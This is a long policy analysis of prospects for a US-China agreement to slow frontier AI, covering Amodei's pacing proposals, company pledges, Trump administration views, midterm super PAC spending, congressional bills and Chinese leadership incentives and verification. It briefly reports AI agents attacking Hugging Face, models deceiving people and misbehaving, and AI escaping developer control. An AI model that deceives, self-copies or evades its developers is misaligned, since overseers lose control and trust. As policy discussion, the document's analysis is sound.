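Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies turned to Washington. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. An agreement among the companies could also break antitrust law, as one of the OpenAI signers acknowledged.

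Signers differed on the first step. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin with American rules requiring companies to disclose how they train and use their most advanced systems, while building the means to verify an international agreement. His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China could start a coordinated slowdown on their own.

### Amodei's three steps

In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and argued that companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

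Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models can do both, which lets researchers study these behaviors directly. He believes even one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but would spend more time making them safe.

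His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments that each side can verify.

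Amodei's third step concerns China. He insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on chip exports, better protection against model theft and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a CBS interview, he described the chance that China would carry on while Western companies slowed down as the hardest dilemma of all, Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"* (2026) reports. His position is close to the one in Anthropic's paper on 2028, except that he now wants to use some of the American lead to slow down.

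The essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One of the middle levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements on missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites can count missiles but can't detect self-improvement. It cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

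The same piece expresses doubt that Amodei can slow down and hold China back at the same time. It uses a mathematical model of a two-country race that researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute developed. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the countries, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure both countries are that there is a prize to win. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

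Amodei plans for that last case and would use export controls to stop the sprint. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The author therefore wanted more than one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. This is a good criticism of relying on export controls alone. Amodei could answer that controls still limit how far a fearless rival can get, and that he can't count on Chinese leaders becoming afraid in time.

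### What the companies endorsed and what they did

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier AI development. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

The companies have acted mainly on that promise. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given the evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to open up to American evaluators they invited, they would presumably resist Chinese inspectors far more.

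Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they don't slow it down. There is less evidence of companies slowing down. According to Zvi, Altman said in July that OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with its misbehaving models. But a company that stops to repair its own systems is acting in its own interest and can start again when it likes. No leading company has accepted a lasting limit on its rate of progress that others could enforce.

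Anthropic's proposals to Congress were also milder than its chief executive's essay. In October the company was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. These powers might stop a disaster at the last moment, but they would not give researchers an extra year or two. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

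In November, Amodei published a stronger outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a federal law that includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some means of pacing the whole frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would help negotiators by showing whether he objects to the pause itself or only to pausing without China.

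In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the companies should set the pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he would rather not trust the industry to regulate itself. A leader often benefits when everyone has to slow down, because its rivals lose the chance to catch up. This doesn't make the danger less real, but it gives politicians a reason to write the limits themselves.

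### Trump and the fear of losing

Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days. He dismissed them as "negative forces", called the fear of AI a "hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", The New Indian Express reports.

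Such beliefs make a deal much harder to justify. Suppose a leader thinks his country has a 50 per cent chance of winning the race and that racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe, which he values at −400. He values a mutual pause at zero. If he values winning at 60, racing is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.1 × 400 = −10, so he prefers the pause. If he values winning at 100, racing is worth +10, so he refuses the pause. These numbers are invented, but they show that two leaders who agree about the danger can still disagree about a deal because one values winning more.

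Executives who now want Washington to slow down must contend with this view of the race, which their own industry promoted for years. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had argued against safety regulation by calling a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

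The fear of losing the race may also be exaggerated. ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to hold back Chinese companies too. It adds that each advance in AI takes several times more compute than the one before. A company that gave up a large share of its compute would therefore fall behind by less than one might expect.

If, for illustration, a year of progress takes four times as much compute, six months of progress takes twice as much. A company limited to half of its compute would then be about six months behind where it would otherwise have been. ChinaTalk puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind, so they could nearly catch up if they kept going at full speed. But they probably couldn't, because they would have less new American work to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and that Washington could regulate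 alone. A president who thinks only the lead matters might still be unwilling to risk losing part of it.

On 29 September, four days after announcing the dialogue with China, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

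Trump's November promise of "joint guardrails" with Xi was warmer than anything he had said in September. He has become more willing to talk about precautions, and in June his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but he still hasn't accepted a limit on the speed of the American industry as a whole. Alberto reports that Altman tried another approach, hinting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize might appeal to Trump more than arguments about risk, especially if he could present a deal as a victory.

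### The companies' money in the midterm elections

The disagreement inside the industry also spread to election campaigns, where two networks of super PACs supported opposite policies on AI. Super PACs are political groups that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) identifies some of the backers.

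| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and Amodei | Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future's success rate looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help defeat him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. The victory angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman, the company's president, then withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. He had already given it $25 million earlier in the year. So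 when OpenAI endorsed preparations for a slowdown in July, its president was a major donor to the main group opposing strict regulation.

Both networks became more cautious after the summer. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change to a backlash in both parties. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

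Some of that money went to Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, their side lost nine.

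These defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in states where Republicans usually win, and many of the losing candidates would probably have lost anyway. But the results make the industry less frightening to legislators. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to worry more about voters than about spending by AI companies. The companies also can't rely on the winners they help to support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then supported state regulations that its donors opposed.

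### What the polls asked

In an early October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent chose "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. Majorities in both parties chose "too fast". On election day, two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

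None of these questions mentions China. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still oppose a slowdown that lets another country take the lead. If, for example, a third of the 64 per cent would change their minds if only the United States slowed down, support would fall to about 43 per cent. A mutual slowdown might retain those people, but it would lose others who don't trust Beijing to keep its word. Pollsters could measure these effects by asking one group about a slowdown in general, another about one that China doesn't join and a third about an agreement with inspections. Until they do, a politician can't treat the 64 per cent as support for a deal with China.

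How much the issue mattered to voters is also uncertain. Exit polling found that 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But HR NEWS reports that voters don't rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, since people may call many issues important when a pollster mentions them but rank only one or two at the top.

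The exit poll also combined AI with data centres. Opposition to data centres has much to do with electricity bills, and 43 cities voted to restrict their construction. A voter worried about bills might be satisfied if the company moved its chips to another county and paid for its own power station, which would do nothing to slow AI. A treaty with China would do little to lower that voter's bill. Anger about data centres is politically useful to people who want a slowdown, but they can't count on angry voters to support the particular measures they need.

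### The new Congress

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped them in important races. The new members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state laws on AI. Some returning members want to begin with investigations, and Senator Ed Markey suggested that technology executives would face many subpoenas.

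Several members of Congress have already proposed federal standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Besides the independent audits, the bill would require reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk.

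Supporters of federal rules disagree about whether those rules should replace state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws, while Amodei wrote in November that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that dislike regulation may accept federal rules that replace stricter state ones, so a bill that leaves state laws in place could lose votes it needs.

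Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for domestic AI safety rules and communication with China. The government would set standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and developers would have to report dangerous failures. She also wants a secure line to China like the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The failure reports would give US officials information to share over that line.

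The Democrats' majority won't be enough to pass these plans. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate will have 44 Republicans from January, so supporters would need at least four of them even if everyone else voted yes. Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto the bill. Overriding him would be very hard, because it would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least eleven Republicans. He might, however, sign a bill that only required testing and reports.

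### From safety at home to a deal with Beijing

Many members of Congress who want safer AI also want tighter chip controls. They see no conflict, because both policies restrain someone they distrust. Amodei also supports both. In his November essay, as Zvi notes, he asked Congress to pass the Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts along with rules for American companies. A deal with Beijing is different, because members would have to accept that China gets something in return.

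Support for regulating AI at home probably carries over to some measures with China. A senator who votes for domestic incident reports has little reason to oppose an incident channel, and shared testing wouldn't require any new chip sales. The same support shouldn't be expected for a chips-for-safety deal. The new majority may well resist one more than the old majority did, since Democratic leaders have attacked Trump for already giving away too much. A treaty would need the same eleven Republican senators as an override, and they would have to trust China as well as agree to regulate AI.

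Domestic rules could also make a deal with China seem less necessary. In Putnam's model, politicians accept a foreign agreement when having none looks worse. If voters are mainly angry with American companies, Congress can respond with an American law, which doesn't require Xi's agreement. Members could then tell voters they had dealt with the problem, even if Chinese companies were still racing.

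A strict limit might have the opposite effect. Tests and reports cost companies fairly little, but a cap on research compute would hurt them, and they would complain that their Chinese rivals faced no such cap. They would then have a strong reason to lobby for an agreement that bound China too, and senators who had voted for the cap would have a reason to help. But the companies might find it easier to lobby for repeal, using the old argument about losing to China.

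## What Beijing could accept

An agreement that bound both Chinese and American companies would need the consent of a few people in Beijing who seldom explain their decisions. Their plans, laws and speeches show a good deal about what they want from AI, but they have said very little in public about a slowdown, so how they would judge one is much harder to tell.

### Who decides

Xi Jinping makes the final decision on important questions. He leads the Communist Party, chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and heads the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven-member inner circle. Below him, many agencies share responsibility for AI policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans. The Cyberspace Administration regulates chatbots, and the Ministry of State Security handles counterintelligence and protects secrets. The Foreign Ministry has a Coordinator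 for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo. The National Development and Reform Commission, which steers investment and growth, also represents China on AI governance. Its deputy head announced this year's main conference on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026).

A slowdown would demand most from the armed forces, the security services and the laboratories, but diplomats and trade officials do most of the talking with the Americans. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting names four officials who attended with Xi: his chief of staff, the foreign minister, the vice-premier in charge of trade and the Party secretary of the host province. None of the four commands troops or runs an intelligence service, though the report says others also attended. Xi could overrule a reluctant general or spy chief, but he would have to want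 the deal enough to do so.

Evidence about the internal debate is thin. The Party doesn't publish its leaders' discussions of AI, and Chinese newspapers don't report quarrels between ministries. Scholars who appear in the state press may know what officials think, or only what can be printed. Foreign commentators who claim that one camp in Beijing is winning the argument over AI safety are mostly guessing.

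### What the leadership wants from AI

China's published AI plans put economic growth first. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls AI "a powerful engine of economic development" (quoted in Werbach 2025) and set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, argues that China treats AI as a means to other goals, and that its leading developers care less than American ones about building human-level AI. If he is right, Beijing would give up less than Washington by accepting a ceiling on the most advanced models, because factories and hospitals could go on adopting existing ones. But he was writing in late 2025, before AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, and Chinese leaders may since have changed their minds about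 how much the most advanced models matter.

Xi also wants China to make the technology itself. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so that foreigners could not cut China off. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September. A chips-for-safety deal would therefore offer Beijing foreign chips, which it wants in the short run but is trying to stop relying on.

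China's armed forces want AI for "intelligentised" warfare, which includes drones, faster intelligence analysis and help for commanders. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman said all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. His statement was therefore partly a criticism of the United States, and it isn't evidence of what Chinese engineers are building.

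The Party's concern for its own power gives officials a reason to care about controlling AI even if they don't believe in superintelligence. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators assess chatbots before companies offer them to the public. A model that doesn't follow its instructions could spread banned opinions long before it could threaten humanity.

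### How seriously Beijing takes the risks

Chinese leaders have repeatedly warned about AI. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a "security barrier" around AI and closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses, according to EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). In the same text he described AI as a new arena of great-power rivalry.

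These warnings are hard to interpret partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who promises to prevent AI *anquan* risks may mean a runaway system, or may mean leaked data, foreign spies and political dissent. Chen's job is to deal with the second kind of risk.

Domestic rules are better evidence of what Beijing could accept than speeches are, because Chinese companies spend time and money complying with them whether or not Washington is watching. Companies must register certain algorithms with the government, and China has amended its cybersecurity law to cover AI. Werbach judges that China has been quicker than the United States to adopt AI laws. In 2025 China also set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. But much of this regulation governs services for the public, so it is weak evidence that officials would restrain a powerful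 model that a laboratory or the army was using internally.

Some Chinese scientists have asked for limits on the technology itself. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a 2024 meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators. The Chinese signers included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. These scientists evidently share many of their American colleagues' fears, and eminent scientists can reach Chinese officials, but nobody outside the leadership knows how far they have persuaded it.

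China has also used AI safety to gain influence. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and a year later it launched one in Shanghai with about thirty countries. Sun, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator, emphasises helping developing countries build their own AI. Such help may be worthwhile, and it earns Beijing goodwill, but it does not restrain the leading laboratories. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI, but did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul, though Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, joined the companies' pledges there.

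A government may sincerely fear runaway AI and still use the subject to embarrass a rival or attract allies. To judge which motive matters more to Beijing, Washington would have to watch what Beijing did when the two conflicted, for instance if a safety test delayed a Chinese model that was about to overtake an American one.

### The Foreign Ministry's answers in September

Two days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about it, and the English version of the reply sounded like a rejection. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

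Guo was more specific in Chinese. Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) quotes him as criticising *weixie xushi*, or "threat narratives". According to the newspaper, he was answering a question about American AI companies that called China's AI a threat to the United States. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* gives a fuller version of the question, which covered both the slowdown and the alleged Chinese threat. Guo's phrase fits the alleged threat much better than the slowdown. He seems to have been objecting to Amodei's description of China, and he did not comment on the slowdown.

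The next day Guo spoke more directly about the risks. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes the statement on the ministry's website, in which he said China had noted the recent remarks from the American industry. He said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials had released on the day of his first answer. It updates a list of risks and recommends precautions.

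In his two answers, Guo agreed that the danger exists and is growing quickly, and he proposed better safeguards and wider diplomacy, neither of which would require Chinese laboratories to train smaller models. He neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, which left Beijing uncommitted and free to negotiate later.

The state press was harsher. Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The charge had an obvious basis, since Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay, though a newspaper editorial isn't government policy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could mean while the United States was restricting China's access to compute. Americans would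 have a better chance of getting China to agree to a slowdown if they didn't present it as a way to stay ahead of China.

### Should the side that is behind welcome a tie?

Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders will eventually accept an enforced tie because they are losing the AI race and would prefer a tie to a probable defeat. On this reasoning, if the United States reached superintelligence first, it might be able to disarm China or bring down its government.

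Beijing seems to fear what an American lead could do. The Defence Ministry opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. The American advantage in compute could become decisive if AI systems do most of the research, because the country with more chips can run more of those systems. The Party also puts control above almost everything else, so it has little reason to want anyone, in China or abroad, to build a machine cleverer than its leaders.

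However, a government that expects to catch up has less reason to accept a draw, and state media give Chinese readers reasons for confidence. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) repeats Stanford's finding that the gap between the best models is very small, and notes that DeepSeek charged $3.96 for the same amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic. The same article quotes a Chinese analyst who acknowledges that the United States is ahead in chips, foundation models and capital. Low prices help Chinese companies win customers but don't show that those companies can win a race to superintelligence. It isn't known which of these comparisons Xi finds more persuasive.

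Beijing would also have to rely on American goodwill. On 16 November, two days before Xi greeted Trump in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option", because others in his administration were pushing for new controls. Trump has two years left in office. If Beijing held back its laboratories and the next president resumed the race, China would have lost time it could not recover.

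Inspections would threaten China's supply of smuggled chips, because the government would have to include them in any honest declaration. American prosecutors could then trace the sellers and close the routes, and Beijing would lose that supply even if the slowdown collapsed a month later. An amnesty for chips already in China would ease this problem, but members of Congress who want tougher enforcement would probably oppose it strongly.

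Both militaries would resist limits on military uses of AI. Werbach doubts, for example, that either government would give up AI that can find unknown flaws in an enemy's software. The same chips can do that work and train commercial models, so it would be difficult to restrict the military work without inspecting the commercial work too.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these objections add up. Suppose Chinese leaders value a secure tie at 0, overtaking the United States at +60 and falling permanently behind at −40. If *p* is their chance of overtaking, racing is worth

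60*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 40.

Chinese leaders should prefer the tie if they put their chance of overtaking the United States below 40 per cent. If inspections and military limits lower the tie's value by 10, to −10, they accept only if they put that chance below 30 per cent. If they also see a one-in-four chance that Washington abandons the deal after learning their secrets, which would lower its value by a further 60, the deal is worth −10 − 0.25 × 60 = −25, and the threshold falls to 15 per cent.

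Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect. If Chinese leaders subtract 30 from the value of racing because they think it could end in disaster for everyone, they accept the same imperfect deal whenever *p* is below 45 per cent. So a country that is behind may well refuse a tie if it worries only about losing, but accept one if it also worries about AI itself. Beijing's real beliefs about this danger are therefore especially important, but the evidence about them is uncertain.

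Plan A's deal isn't a true tie either, because the United States would stay ahead in compute. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for the right to close that gap, and the House majority for tougher chip controls suggests that Congress would oppose it.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear arms control is the closest test of whether Beijing accepts limits when it is behind. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Since 2019 Beijing has refused Trump's proposal for three-way negotiations. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that Guo has called the idea unreasonable and unrealistic because of the difference in arsenal size. China instead proposes that the nuclear powers promise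 not to use nuclear weapons first.

In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join nuclear arms talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He knew that Washington wouldn't. But his condition suggests that Beijing expects the leader to give up its advantage before the follower accepts any limit. An AI slowdown on these terms would begin with American companies waiting while Chinese ones caught up.

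The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack are enough to deter a much larger power, so China could safely stay behind and keep its numbers secret. Nobody knows whether a country six months behind in AI would be similarly safe. If Chinese leaders decided that it wouldn't, they might accept terms on AI that they have always rejected on missiles.

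Beijing's position on nuclear talks has recently softened a little. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. According to an analysis in *Responsible Statecraft*, summarised by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, this is significant because Beijing had not previously agreed to a dedicated three-way discussion of the subject. But the leaders set no dates and did not promise to negotiate limits. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism, though the joint statement left it out.

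Seven years passed between Trump's first proposal and a promise of talks about risk, with no date set. At that pace, an agreement on AI would come long after the developments it was meant to prevent. The earlier talks were also easy to interrupt. China held arms control consultations with the United States in 2023 but suspended them in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Which foreign inspectors China has admitted

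China lets foreigners inspect sensitive sites under some conditions. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and diplomats from twelve countries visited three places in Jilin province between 31 August and 5 September 2026 to see how workers were recovering and destroying chemical weapons (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026*). These visits were easy for Beijing to approve because Japanese troops had abandoned the weapons there, and China wants the world to remember that they did.

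A more useful precedent is the routine inspection of ordinary Chinese chemical plants, which Beijing accepted when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The inspectors work for an international organisation, and every member must follow the same rules. China has never let American officials count its nuclear warheads, so it would probably find an international inspectorate for data centres easier to accept than the American auditors in Plan A or MIRI's draft treaty. Such an inspectorate would also fit the Foreign Ministry's preference for the United Nations.

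Washington wants nearly the opposite. Kratsios has warned against letting the dialogue with China turn into global governance, and American agencies would hesitate to give a large international staff access to American laboratories. The two governments could agree on what to inspect but not on who should inspect it. They might compromise on a small joint team with a few technical experts from countries that both trust, though there are few such countries.

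### What Beijing can promise, and what it can prove

The Chinese system can act fast once Xi has decided. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. No American president could count on Congress to move so quickly. But outsiders then have to judge whether the Chinese government is enforcing the rules on the institutions it most wants to protect.

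| Commitment | Why Beijing could adopt it quickly | Why outsiders might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of major weapons | It matches what the Defence Ministry already says | Foreigners can't inspect the software |
| Incident reports from companies | Network operators must already report serious cyber incidents within hours | The government could hide a military or embarrassing case |
| Tests for extreme risks before release | Regulators already assess public chatbots | They could keep the results secret or exempt internal models |
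| A limit on training at named companies | Officials can give orders to the companies and their data centres | The work could move to a state or military laboratory |

Companies that publish their model weights make some Chinese claims unusually easy to check. British and American testers assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, and anyone who downloads an open model can look for dangerous behaviour without Beijing's permission. This gives outsiders good evidence about released models but none about stronger ones that a laboratory keeps for itself, and an agreement to slow down would depend mainly on those unreleased models.

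Independent audits would be much harder to make credible in China. In the United States, a company that broke an agreement would have to worry about whistleblowers, lawsuits, journalists and hostile congressional committees. The Party's control over China's institutions lets it act quickly, but also makes its promises harder to trust. Chinese auditors, courts and newspapers all answer to the Party, so foreigners would have little reason to believe them even if they honestly reported that a company was keeping to the limits.

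Foreign auditors would need firm legal protection. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees. China broadened its anti-espionage law the same year. An engineer who examined a data centre's records could easily break this law, so Beijing would have to write an exemption and the Ministry of State Security would have to respect it. Granting the exemption would also suggest that Beijing was serious about an agreement, because a government that only wanted to talk would have no reason to grant one.

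Military disclosure is the commitment Beijing is least likely to make. CGTN's *China's nuclear policy injects stability, certainty to the world, says FM spokesperson* (2026) quotes the government's claim that its nuclear policy is highly transparent, yet China doesn't publish how many warheads it has. It is unlikely to be more open about military AI, where a rival could learn a great deal from the design of a single system. Leaving military sites out of a first agreement would make it much easier for Beijing to sign, but Washington would then suspect that any covert project was inside them.

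## How misjudged feasibility can damage safety

Nobody outside Beijing knows what China's leaders would accept, and forecasts about Washington aren't much more reliable. Governments, companies and campaigners still have to act on some view of which measures are possible. If they overrate a deal's chances, they may give things up for it and get nothing back. They may also underrate its chances and never do the work that would have made it possible.

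### Expecting too much

Too much optimism about a deal can lead a government to make concessions in return for a promise the other side doesn't care about. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, the article behind Carnegie's "AI safety in parallel", rejects trading chips for safety for this reason. He argues that making AI safe takes constant effort on problems that keep changing, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. Inspectors would have trouble catching this because they can't easily tell whether a laboratory's safety team is trying, even though they can count chips.

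Restraint that the rival doesn't match can be more dangerous. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and Moscow didn't admit to the programme until 1992. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet cheating probably harmed the United States less than it might have. An AI slowdown would be different, because Washington would be holding back a technology it badly wants.

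The Plan A scenario gives a hidden Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of winning and concludes that Beijing wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raises the related objection that Beijing could gain even if the project failed, because the deal would still have slowed the Americans. That's fair, but the deal would slow China's open laboratories too, so Beijing would come out ahead only if it cared more about holding back the Americans than about its own progress.

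Hopes for a large agreement can also crowd out smaller ones, because a summit can cover only a few subjects and a president can take on only a few fights with Congress. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, many campaigners expected a binding global treaty. Governments produced a short political accord instead, and took six more years to reach the Paris agreement, which relies on each country's own pledges. But ambitious talks sometimes lead to smaller agreements. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on abolishing nuclear weapons, but their talks helped produce the treaty on intermediate-range missiles a year later.

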